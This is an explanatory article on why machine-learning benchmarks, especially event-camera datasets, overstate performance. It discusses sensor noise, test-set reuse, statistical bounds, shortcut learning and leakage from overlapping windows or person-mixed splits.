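# Why benchmarks built on controlled data overstate machine-learning performance, and what noisy real-world tests show

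## Benchmarks, test sets and event cameras

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Models are scored on a test set, a group of examples kept out of training. A model often scores lower under the conditions of use than on the benchmark, although people who build on it tend to treat the benchmark score as a forecast. The difference between the two scores is the model's performance gap.

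An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel independently, as they happen, instead of taking frames. Researchers value these cameras for fast motion and difficult light, but event-camera benchmarks have often left out those conditions.

In *Temporal Binary Representation for Event-Based Action Recognition*, Undri Innocenti, Becattini and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network that correctly identified 99.62% of the test clips in DVS128 Gesture, a dataset of 11 hand and arm gestures. In *N-ImageNet*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2021) recorded a far larger event-camera dataset. The best classifier they tried on it scored 48.93%, and accuracy fell further when they changed the lighting or the camera's movement. Comparing the two scores proves little, because random guessing would score about 9% on the 11 gestures but only 0.1% on N-ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

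A fairer comparison keeps the list of classes the same. Undri Innocenti and colleagues had seven people perform the same 11 gestures in front of a different event camera, at varying speeds, scales and camera angles and in uneven light. Their network, still trained only on the original dataset, classified 73.16% of the 231 new clips correctly, a drop of 26 points. The cause is hard to identify because the people, camera, speed, viewpoint and light all changed at once.

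### Training, tuning and testing

A classifier assigns each example to one of a list of classes. It contains numbers called parameters, often millions of them, which a training program adjusts to make its outputs match the labels in the training set. Researchers choose other things themselves, such as the network's design or how finely to slice the data in time. Trying several options and keeping the best is called tuning.

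The textbook method splits the examples into three sets. Researchers fit the parameters on the training set, compare modelling options on the validation set, and use the test set only once, for the final measurement. A researcher who tunes on the test set gets a score that is partly luck, because some options will happen to suit those particular examples.

In *A Low Power, Fully Event-Based Gesture Recognition System*, Amir, Taba and colleagues split the 29 people they recorded into two groups, 23 for training and six for what they called out-of-sample validation. Undri Innocenti and colleagues kept that split. Their method packs several short slices of the event stream into one image, and they compared slice lengths and numbers of slices per image by accuracy on this same dataset. The 99.62% comes from 2.5-millisecond slices, packed eight to an image. Longer slices lowered accuracy and shorter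 ones brought no gain, so the result was probably not sensitive to the exact choice. The inflation from choosing settings on this dataset may therefore be tiny, but the score alone is not enough to confirm that.

Scores this close to 100% have a separate weakness. A perfect score sets only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a better model would get the same score. Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues (2015) made this point in *Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*, where they released two datasets that they hoped would stay hard for years. Their best starting result was 83.44% on N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.30% on N-Caltech101, which has 101 categories. *A Comprehensive Survey on Event Camera Representation Learning* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) now lists 99.9% and 92.1%. Its top entry for the gesture dataset is still the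 2020 method, at 99.58% without the catch-all "other" class. On DailyDVS-200, a newer set of everyday actions with many more classes, the best entry is 54.65%.

### Why researchers control their data

The makers of a controlled dataset fix or script the light, motion, background and sensor settings. A field recording is made in the conditions of use, or close to them, and its makers have little control over what happens. Many datasets fall between the two. For the gesture recordings, Amir and colleagues stood one person at a time against a stationary background and had each perform all 11 gestures in sequence, including waves, arm circles, air guitar and a gesture the person invented. They varied the light among three combinations of daylight, fluorescent and LED lamps, but chose these to control the effects of shadows and fluorescent flicker.

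Object-recognition datasets are recorded under much tighter control. Orchard and colleagues made event-camera versions of two familiar image collections, MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits) and Caltech101 (8,709 pictures of objects). A still event camera produces no useful events when pointed at a still picture, so they used two motors to move the camera. They placed it 23 centimetres from a monitor and shut the rig in a cupboard to keep out changes in the room light. For every picture, the camera made the same three short rotations, 100 milliseconds apart, tracing a triangle.

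The 2015 researchers moved the camera and kept the picture still because a monitor redraws its image in steps, and an earlier dataset of digits sliding across a screen carries a clear trace of the 75-hertz refresh. They rotated the camera because rotation shifts near and far objects across the view equally. When a camera slides sideways past a real scene, near objects cross the view faster than far ones, and a flat picture cannot reproduce that difference. For N-ImageNet, Kim and colleagues slid their camera in a sealed chamber, five times a second around a square path three millimetres across the diagonal. By the 2015 argument, their recordings must differ somewhat from what the real objects would have produced.

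Some benchmark makers also clean the samples. Shiba, Aoki and Gallego explain in *Simultaneous Motion And Noise Estimation with Event Cameras* that nobody can say for certain which events in a real recording are noise. One widely used benchmark for noise filters therefore starts from real recordings, removes events aggressively, treats the rest as pure signal and adds known noise, so that every event has a label. Shiba and colleagues warn that this cleaning may also remove real events, which would make the ground truth (the reference labels) slightly wrong.

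Researchers had practical reasons for making event datasets from existing pictures. In 2015 there were almost no public event recordings to collect and label, whereas Caltech101 pictures were already labelled. Kim and colleagues judged it infeasible to record real instances of thousands of object categories by hand. Using the same scripted motion for every picture also makes the recordings comparable and lets other laboratories repeat the procedure. The 2015 rig needed under half a second per picture and could record all of MNIST unattended in less than nine and a half hours. However, the resulting dataset covers only a small part of the very wide range of output an event camera can produce.

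### How an event-camera pixel works

Each pixel stores the logarithm of the brightness at which it last responded. It compares that stored value with the present one, and when the two differ by the contrast threshold C, it emits an event. Ren and colleagues write the event as (x, y, t, p): the pixel's position, the time, and a polarity of +1 for brighter or −1 for darker. The condition for an event is

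|L(now) − L(last event)| ≥ C,

where L is log brightness. The pixel then updates its stored value and waits for the next change.

A large change produces several events. Hu, Liu and Delbruck's *v2e*, a program that turns ordinary video into realistic synthetic events, computes the number by dividing the change in log brightness by the threshold C and rounding down. If the brightness at a pixel doubles, its natural logarithm rises by 0.693. With C = 0.2 the division gives 3.47, so the pixel emits three events. With C = 0.3 it gives 2.31, so the pixel emits two. In both cases 0.093 is left over and counts towards the next event. The number of events depends only on the ratio of new to old brightness, so doubling a dim light has the same effect as doubling a bright one. Halving the light gives the same number of events with negative polarity.

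In practice, the threshold varies between pixels on the same chip. Hu and colleagues model this variation as a bell curve centred on about 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Under that model, a doubling of brightness triggers two events at roughly 93 pixels in 100, one event at six and three events at one. Users can also adjust the threshold between about 0.1 and 0.4, so two laboratories can point the same model of camera at the same scene and record different data.

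Event-camera pixels respond more slowly in dim light because their circuits take longer to settle at a new level, so events from a passing edge arrive late and spread out. In a simulation by Hu and colleagues, cutting the light to a tenth reduced the events per edge from about five to about two. They also filmed a moving white bar with a real camera, and when they made the scene 500 times darker, the smear of events at the bar's edge grew from under 2 milliseconds to about 15. Their work was partly a correction to papers in their field that had claimed event cameras have no motion blur and respond within microseconds. They report that typical users see delays of one to a few milliseconds.

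### False events

An ideal pixel facing an unchanging scene would emit no events, but real pixels emit some, called background activity. Graca and Delbruck (2021), in *Unraveling the paradox of intensity-dependent DVS pixel noise*, describe two sources, one dominant in bright light and the other in dim light. In bright light, charge leaks through a switch in the pixel, which makes the stored value drift and triggers false events at regular intervals. Hu and colleagues put the typical rate at one every ten seconds. In dim light, the random arrival of photons and electrons makes the pixel's voltage jitter and sometimes cross the threshold. This shot noise can exceed one event per second at every pixel, and Graca and Delbruck measured a steep rise in it below about 1 lux.

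The jitter is estimated at about 0.056 log units in dim light and 0.02 in bright light, against usual thresholds of 0.15 to 0.5. Lowering the threshold lets the camera detect fainter changes, but the rate of false events then rises very fast, following the tail of a bell curve. Heat adds to the problem because the leakage depends strongly on temperature, as *Neuromorphic Computing and Sensing in Space* (2022) notes.

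A hot pixel is a faulty pixel that fires continuously at a high rate, whatever the scene, because its threshold is abnormally low or its switch leaks badly. *Noise2Params* (2026) describes how to find hot pixels by recording a uniform, static scene and looking for pixels whose event counts are too extreme for a Poisson process, the standard model of independent random arrivals. Some pixels turn hot or cold only briefly during a recording, so a list made once can miss them.

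Flicker from a fluorescent tube and moving shadows are real changes in brightness, so the camera is working correctly when it records them. But the events they produce are unrelated to the gesture or object that the model is meant to recognise.

Background activity adds up quickly. If each pixel of a 240 by 180 sensor emits one false event per second, the sensor produces 43,200 false events per second. Many classifiers read the event stream in short windows; *Learning from Noise* (Kowalczyk, Jeziorek and Kryjak, 2025) uses windows of 50 milliseconds for recordings of this size. One such window holds 43,200 × 0.05 = 2,160 false events, enough to mark about one pixel in twenty. The N-Caltech101 recordings average about 115,000 events over 300 milliseconds, or some 19,000 per window, so the noise adds around 11%. At ten false events per pixel per second, the highest rate in the filter tests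 of Shiba and colleagues, each window holds 21,600 false events, which outnumber the recorded ones.

Nobody can yet calculate the right noise level for an arbitrary setting. *Event-based Vision* (2019), a standard survey of the field, said that a model able to predict noise under any light and any camera settings was far off, and Shiba and colleagues still describe the noise as not fully characterised. A dataset recorded at one light level, one temperature and one threshold therefore captures only one of many noise levels, and a good score on it is a poor guide to the score at another.

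### Three causes of a performance gap

A model can do worse in use than on its benchmark for reasons unrelated to the sensor, though sensor noise is an obvious possible cause.

Leakage occurs when a model receives information about the test examples during training. If clips of the same person were in both the training set and the test set, a network could score well by learning how that person moves. Amir and colleagues prevented this by reserving all clips of six people for testing. Near-duplicate samples can also cause leakage.

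Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of scores that comes from repeatedly using the same test set to choose models. It can happen without misconduct, even when each team uses the test set only once. Ren and colleagues list 19 methods with scores on the gesture dataset, and if each team kept the published split, all 19 were tested on the same six people.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it later receives. It can come from a darker room, a hotter sensor, a faster wave of the hand, or a camera with a different threshold.

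Leakage and adaptive overfitting raise the benchmark score above what the model would score on fresh data of the same kind. Under distribution shift, the benchmark score can be accurate for its own conditions but misleading about others. A new test set recorded in the old way can therefore reveal adaptive overfitting, and also leakage if its makers keep the new examples separate from the training data, but it doesn't measure the effect of shift. A test under new conditions combines all three effects. The 231 new gesture clips were such a test, with a different camera, different speeds and different light. Distribution shift is therefore the most likely source of most of the 26 lost points, but the experiment can't separate the three effects.

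## What a test score can guarantee in theory

A test score estimates a model's true accuracy, the share of right answers it would give over an endless supply of examples from the same source as the test set. Because the test set is a finite sample, the score lands somewhat above or below the true accuracy by chance. Statistical theory gives a limit on how far off the score is likely to be, but that limit holds only under conditions that benchmarks often don't meet.

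### One model, scored once

The standard limit is Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 about averages of independent quantities. For a model scored on n examples it reads

P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n).

The left side is the probability that the score misses the true accuracy by more than ε. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin for 95% confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 test examples, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. With 100 examples, it is 13.6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

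The inequality holds for any model and any task, so a ten-line program and a network with a billion parameters get the same margin. Because it is this general, the margin is wider than necessary for very accurate models. If the true accuracy is 95%, the usual bell-curve calculation gives a margin of about 0.4 points for 10,000 examples. Many papers report neither margin. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (Biderman and Scheirer, 2020) lists this omission among the field's common faults and notes that researchers rarely check whether a new record is statistically significant.

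The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Researchers settled on the model before anyone scored it on the test set.
- The test examples are independent of one another.
- The examples come from the conditions in which people will use the model.

The inequality still holds without the last of these, but it then limits the error in estimating accuracy under the test's own conditions, which may not be the accuracy a user cares about.

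### Many models, one test set

Suppose a team scores k models on the same test set of n examples, having fixed all the models in advance. By the union bound, the chance that at least one score differs from that model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write the resulting bound as 2k exp(−2ε²n). Solving for the margin ε puts k inside a logarithm, so the margin grows slowly as models are added. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, going from one model to a million widens the margin from 1.4 points to 3.0.

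Even that is pessimistic. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) replaced Hoeffding's inequality with exact probabilities for ImageNet, the photograph benchmark on which N-ImageNet is based. It found that with the 50,000 ImageNet images used for scoring, a team could test 257,397 models of typical accuracy and be 95% confident that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, which is cruder, would allow only about 550 models.

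They also compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If the models made their mistakes independently, the figure would be 62%. Because similar models tend to get the same images right by chance, testing many of them gives fewer independent chances of a score that is high by luck. Allowing for the similarity raised the permitted number of models about fourfold.

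All of this assumes that the models were fixed in advance, but researchers usually look at a score, change something and test again. As Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains, the model then depends on the test data, and the classic guarantee no longer applies.

When a researcher uses earlier scores to choose the next model, the union bound has to cover every model that any sequence of scores could have led to. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, and the researcher might react differently to each one. As Mania and colleagues note, this allows up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible models at round k. With 10,000 examples and 100 rounds, the margin is about 21 points, compared with 2 points for 100 models fixed in advance. Ignoring logarithms of n, the margin grows in proportion to √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n).

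Choosing submissions based on earlier scores can push real scores far from the truth, as well as invalidating the proof. Blum and Hardt showed this with an attack on competition leaderboards that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits k random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels, as in their simulation. Each random list scores 50%, give or take about 0.8 points. The lists the attacker keeps score about 50.6% on average on those particular labels, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. By a rough calculation, 400 random lists produce a vote that scores about 57%, although its true accuracy is still 50%. That 7-point error is twice the 3.5-point margin that the union bound gives for that many models fixed in advance, even though the final vote is the only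 submission that depends on earlier scores.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a procedure an honest analyst might well follow can inflate a test score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples (the "holdout set"), each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by coin toss. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training set, and combined them into a simple vote. No classifier can beat 50% on coin tosses, yet this one scored over 63% on the test set because the analyst had used that set twice, first to select attributes and then to score the classifier.

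Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the test set. When the analyst asks for a model's accuracy, for example, the program compares its accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the test set. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test figure with a little random noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that few of them draw on the budget. In the coin-toss experiment, it prevented the false 63%, and when the researchers planted a weak real signal in 20 attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier. They ran it with looser settings than their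 proof requires, so the experiment supports the idea but does not test the theorem.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. The leaderboard publishes a new score only when it beats the best so far by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old best. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the number of steps is limited and an attacker learns little from each submission. With k submissions and a test set of n examples, the error of the published best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the participants choose their models. However, participants cannot see genuine improvements smaller than the step.

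Most benchmarks use neither safeguard. Moritz Hardt remarks in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had prescribed locking them in a vault. Even so, researchers who rebuilt popular image test sets found little adaptive overfitting.

Theory offers some reasons for the mild outcome, besides the similarity of models. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect using the Ladder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the number of scores an attacker needs for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes,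 started from a good model and gained about 3 points after 5,000 scores. Ordinary tuning is less efficient than a deliberate attack, so most honest teams would probably gain less than 3 points from that many tries.

This is less reassuring for small benchmarks. Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only the hard-to-classify examples in n, and only the labels still plausible for each example in the number of classes. On the DVS128 gesture benchmark, the best models misclassify only a handful of clips, so a few lucky answers can decide which method scores highest.

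### Many clips, few people

The test examples in the gesture dataset are not independent, because clips from the same session share the same person and kind of light. Amir and colleagues recorded the dataset's 1,342 clips in 122 sessions. The six people reserved for testing account for 25 of those sessions, or roughly 280 clips.

If the 280 clips were independent, Hoeffding's margin would be about 8 points. But clips of one person share a body, a pace and a way of moving, and clips from one session also share the light. At the other extreme, if a model got either all of a person's clips right or all of them wrong, there would be only six independent observations, and the margin would be 55 points, too wide to be useful.

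Survey statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. With n clips, m from each person, and a correlation r between the results on two clips of the same person, the sample carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent clips. Here m is about 47. A modest correlation of 0.1 reduces the 280 clips to about 50, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to 12. Recording more clips of the same six people would hardly help. At r = 0.1 the effective number can never exceed 60, even with a million clips. Only more people would raise it.

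How much accuracy varies between people depends on the task and the method. On MSRC-12, another gesture dataset, *Distribution of Action Movements (DAM)* (2023) reports accuracy for each person after training on everyone else. It ranges from 76% to nearly 100%, perhaps partly because participants received their instructions in different forms (video, pictures or text). If accuracy on the DVS128 gestures varied between people with a standard deviation of just 5 points, an average over six people would have a standard error of about 2 points.

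Published methods differ by about that much. *Ultra-low Latency Spiking Neural Networks with Spatio-Temporal Compression and Synaptic Convolutional Block* (2022) lists six, with scores from 96.87% to 98.96%, a range of about six clips. *Temporal-Guided Spiking Neural Networks for Event-Based Human Action Recognition* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still uses the original split. Its two new networks reach 97.6% on all 11 gestures, about one clip better than the 97.2% of the network they build on.

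These methods are all tested on the same six people, so an unusually easy group would raise all their scores and leave the differences largely intact. Comparing methods on shared examples is therefore more precise than the separate scores' margins of error suggest. Still, a different method might do best on another six people.

The same reasoning applies to the harder gesture test, which Undri Innocenti and colleagues recorded with only seven people. With a correlation of 0.1 between clips of the same person, the 231 clips give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the standard error of the score is about 6 points. The 26-point drop is too large to be due to chance, but the true drop could easily be 15 points or 35.

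When researchers split clips at random instead of by person, the same people usually appear in both the training and test sets, so the score is not evidence of how well a model works on new people. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) criticises a drone-rescue system for this. On *FR-GESTURE* (2026), a seven-person dataset of gestures for rescue robots, scores fell markedly when the test used people absent from training.

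### When the conditions change

Distribution shift differs from the other two problems in that no amount of data from the old conditions can fix it. A simple mixture shows why. Take a model that is 95% accurate on clean input and 60% accurate on noisy input. If a share p of the test examples is noisy, its expected score is

95(1 − p) + 60p = 95 − 35p.

The same model scores 94.3% when 2% of the test is noisy and 77.5% when half is noisy, and each score is correct for its own mixture. With a million test examples, 2% of them noisy, the 94.3% would be accurate to within about 0.14 points for that mixture, but it would still be 17 points too high for a user whose input is noisy half the time.

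The example is easier than real cases because a user who knows both accuracies and the new value of p can calculate the new score. Usually, the benchmark reports only one average, nobody knows how much of the future input will be noisy, and the noise takes forms that were not in the test set.

Can anything be promised about new conditions without labelled examples from them? The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model chosen from some family of classifiers, they proved that

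error in use ≤ error in test conditions + ½d + λ.

The middle term, ½d, measures how much the inputs differ between the test conditions and the conditions of use. Any two classifiers from the family will disagree at some rate under the test conditions and at some rate under the conditions of use. The term equals the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of classifiers in the family. Estimating it requires no labels, because it depends only on whether the classifiers agree.

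The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single classifier in the family can achieve across the two sets of conditions. It accounts for cases where the inputs look alike but the right answers have changed. If a raised hand means "stop" in the test data and "hello" in use, no classifier can do well on both, however similar the images.

In the mixture example, the error is 5.7% under test conditions, where 2% of the input is noisy. In use, the noisy share rises by 48 percentage points, to 50%, so ½d can be as large as 0.48. It reaches that value if the family contains two classifiers that agree on every clean input and disagree on every noisy one. The theorem then limits the error in use to 53.7% plus λ. The actual error is 22.5%, so the limit is correct but too loose to help anyone decide whether to use the model.

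The guarantee is usually weaker still for large neural networks. They can represent so many functions that, if the new inputs are recognisably different from the old ones (because they come from another camera, say), some pair of networks will agree on nearly all the old inputs and disagree on nearly all the new ones. Then ½d is close to 1, and the upper limit on the error is about 100%, which is uninformative. Nobody can measure λ, either, without labelled examples from the conditions of use, and anyone who has enough of those can score the model on them directly.

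The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model in the family, including some that make absurd predictions on new inputs. A particular model may do far better, depending on what it has learned to rely on, but an ordinary test score contains very little information about that.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers swapped the positions of the stars and moons,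 it classified the pictures by position instead of shape.

Under the original conditions, position and shape predict the label equally well, so a network that uses either one gets a perfect score. Hoeffding's inequality applies to both networks. Keeping the test examples separate from the training examples does not help tell the networks apart, because the same procedure produced both sets and position coincides with shape in each.

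Controlled recording can create such coincidences. For example, researchers making an event-camera dataset of falls and ordinary movements might film the falls on a mat in a darker corner of the laboratory. Dim light raises the rate of false events, so a network could recognise falls by the background noise. If noise identifies the right class in 98% of clips and a rule based on movement does so in 95%, anyone who picks the model with the higher score will pick the one that relies on noise. In a home, where the light has nothing to do with falling, that model would do no better than chance.

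A benchmark may also fail to distinguish between models even when none uses an obvious shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these models a team gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the network's random starting parameters.

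A basic epidemic model illustrates the idea. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. An infection rate of 0.3 a day with a recovery rate of 0.1 gives the same early growth as an infection rate of 0.5 with a recovery rate of 0.3, so the two cases look the same in data from the first weeks. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 9% in the second. The height of the peak depends on the ratio of the two rates, and more data from the first weeks would only give a more precise estimate of their difference.

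D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in practice. They trained fifty copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on some kinds of degraded images, such as pixelated ones. A team that trained one copy and tested it only on ordinary images would not know how well it handled those degraded images.

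Underspecification makes the mixture example more worrying. A second model could also be 95% accurate on clean input but 85% accurate on noisy input, compared with 60% for the first. On a test with 2% noisy input, the two models score 94.3% and 94.8%, a difference well inside the 1.4-point margin for 10,000 examples. With half the input noisy, they score 77.5% and 90.0%. The first test can distinguish the models, but only if someone scores its 200 noisy examples separately. The margin on those examples is just under 10 points, and the models' accuracies on them differ by 25 points.

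## Re-examining datasets: leaks and shortcuts that raise scores

Researchers can look for leakage and shortcuts without collecting new data. They can delete the information that a task should depend on and train a model on the rest. If the score hardly changes, the model did not need that information. They can also keep the same data and type of model but split the examples differently between training and testing.

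### Event recordings without their timing

Event cameras record timing more precisely than ordinary cameras, which is one of their main advantages. Many researchers therefore used N-MNIST and N-Caltech101, the event-camera versions of the digit and object pictures, to test spiking neural networks. The artificial neurons in these networks exchange brief pulses and can, in principle, compute with the pulses' exact times. In *Is Neuromorphic MNIST neuromorphic?*, Iyer, Chua and Li (2018) checked whether the timing in the two datasets helped with recognition.

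They kept only the events that signalled a brighter pixel during the first of the camera's three scripted movements, which lasted about a tenth of a second. They counted these events at each pixel and divided each count by the highest one. This turned every recording into a single greyscale image with no timing information. An ordinary image network trained on these images identified 99.23% of the N-MNIST test digits, while HATS, the best event-based method in their comparison, had scored 99.1%. On N-Caltech101, the still images gave 78.01%, against 64.2% for HATS.

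The digit result is effectively a tie, since 0.13 points is 13 digits out of 10,000. A tie still supports the argument, because the stills had lost all their timing and most of their events. The 14-point lead on N-Caltech101 is harder to interpret because the network had already trained on ImageNet photographs, which may account for part of the lead. The experiment also doesn't show whether timing contributes to the higher scores of newer methods.

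The scripted camera movements explain this. Because the pictures were flat and still, the picture and the script together determine every event, apart from noise. The script is the same for a 3 as for an 8, so any difference between the two recordings comes from the picture, and a count of events per pixel captures most of that difference. By contrast, a real arm circling clockwise sweeps over the same pixels as one circling anticlockwise, and only the order of the events distinguishes them.

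Iyer and colleagues also trained a spiking network on N-MNIST, using a learning rule with an adjustable memory. With a memory of 20 milliseconds, so that only the latest pulses mattered, the network scored 76.25% after one pass through the training data. With 215 milliseconds, about twice the length of the recording, the rule in effect counted pulses, and the score rose to 82.46%. In another run, they had the rule treat every output pulse as if it had come at the same fixed moment. Accuracy was 84.10%, compared with 84.51% when the same settings used the real times. This is weaker evidence than the stills, because the learning rule itself may cause a low score.

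A spiking network's 99% on N-MNIST can still be an accurate measure of digit recognition, but it doesn't show that the network can use timing, which many people wanted the dataset to test.

Walters, Bethi and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroMorse*, argue that later datasets have a milder form of the same problem. They rate the importance of timing as low in N-MNIST and medium in the DVS128 gestures, in event recordings of sign-language letters, and in two sets of spoken words converted to pulses. They note that networks with no memory of earlier input can solve the gesture task. The ratings are their own judgement, and they cite Iyer and colleagues for the claim that removing the timing barely lowers scores rather than testing it themselves. The problem is much better established for the N-MNIST digits than for the gestures.

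Their own dataset puts the 50 most common English words into Morse code, with one input channel for dots and one for dashes. Summing over time would make some words identical, such as "the" and "if", which both contain five dots and one dash. A three-layer spiking network learned to recognise 66% of the 50 training words but found only 4.25% of them in the test set, which consists of articles from Simple Wikipedia. Part of the difficulty was the many other words in the articles, but with those removed the score was still only 12.46%.

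### Near-copies of the same few seconds

In human activity recognition, a program infers what someone is doing (walking, sitting, ironing) from sensors on the body or around the home. A routine step in preparing the data causes leakage.

A wearable sensor delivers one long stream of readings, whereas a classifier needs short examples, so researchers cut the stream into windows. PAMAP2, for instance, is a dataset of nine people with motion sensors on the wrist, chest and ankle, each taking 100 readings a second. Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023), in *Too Good To Be True*, cut it into windows of 512 readings and began a new window every 100 readings. Each window therefore shares 412 readings, or 80%, with the next. In general, if windows of L readings start every s readings, neighbours overlap by

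(L − s) / L.

The leak occurs when researchers shuffle all the windows and put 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. A test window has a neighbour on either side, and the chance that both are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test windows have a near-copy in the training set, usually with the same label because the person was still doing the same activity. A model can then score well by memorising the training windows and matching each test window to its copy.

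Tello and colleagues compared this random split with one that kept related windows together in either the training set or the test set. The scores below are averages of the accuracy on each activity, so common activities do not count more than rare ones.

| Dataset | What the second split keeps together | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN (motion and door sensors in a home) | All windows from one day | 92.9% | 60.1% |
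| PAMAP2 (body sensors) | All windows from one person | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| MHEALTH (body sensors) | All windows from one person | 97.6% | 85.5% |

MILAN had the most overlap, with each window sharing 29 of its 30 sensor events with the next, and it also had the largest drop, at 33 points. Both splits used the same home, so a change of home cannot explain that drop, although day-to-day changes in habits could account for some of it. The drops on PAMAP2 and MHEALTH combine two effects, because the grouped split removes the near-copies and also tests the model on new people. Each of those two scores comes from only two test participants, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

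Hammerla and Plötz (2015), in *Let's (not) stick together*, had earlier isolated the effect of the near-copies by joining runs of adjacent windows into longer blocks and assigning each whole block to either training or testing. The same person could still appear in both sets, but most neighbouring windows stayed together. Accuracy fell significantly on the two datasets they tried, across a range of features and classifiers, and it fell most for long, repetitive activities. This is to be expected, since a few seconds of walking look much like the next few even when the windows do not overlap.

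The practice has persisted. Tello and colleagues list 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that they believe combined windows with random splits, including one that started a three-second window every 0.02 seconds, so that consecutive windows overlapped by more than 99%. They picked these studies because of the fault, so the list does not show how common it is. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for activity recognition on small devices, cites earlier work in which accuracy fell by ten points on average once researchers kept the same people and windows from appearing in both the training and test data. It also cites a finding that the apparent benefit of overlapping windows disappears when models are tested on new people.

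Even when the training and test sets contain different people, the test windows are not independent of one another. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) points out that a 75% overlap between windows gives about four times as many test examples as no overlap, but far less than four times as much evidence. As with the gesture clips, the margin of error should reflect the number of people and recordings.

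The same problem occurs outside activity recognition. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate a person in a disused mine using a phone's magnetic sensor. Neighbouring windows of sensor data overlapped by 99.86%. Splitting the windows randomly into training and test sets overstated performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.14 compared with testing on a new phone and by 0.41 compared with testing on a new person.

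### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

Leakage between people is especially dangerous in diagnosis, because someone who has a disease usually has it in every recording. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example with four people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed predicts the disease poorly here, and a model tested on people who weren't in its training data classifies about half of them correctly. If the researchers instead take ten recordings of each person and split the recordings at random, the model scores 100% by identifying people. For example, the only person in the training set who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy, so the model correctly labels every test recording at that speed as healthy.

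Saeb and colleagues then compared the two ways of splitting on real phone-sensor data, 10,299 windows from 30 people doing six activities. When they split the windows at random, the error was about 2% with only two people in the data and stayed there as they added more. When they put all of each person's windows in either the training set or the test set, the error was 27% for a model trained on one person and tested on another. It fell to about 7% for models trained on 29 people and tested on the thirtieth. The flat 2% is suspicious in itself, since a model that was learning what walking looks like in general ought to improve with data from more people.

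The true error is not known for real data, so the researchers also simulated patients and healthy people, and generated ten extra people to measure it. Splitting the data by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while splitting by recording gave one that was far too low. The gap was largest with few people, because individuals in a small group are easy to tell apart.

They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 (45%) split their data by recording. The median error in those papers was 5.6%, compared with 13.0% in the papers that split by person. The papers covered different diseases and tasks, so the difference between the medians does not isolate the inflation caused by splitting by recording. Readers do not seem to have discounted the flawed studies much, since the two groups had similar median citation counts, 9.0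 and 10.5.

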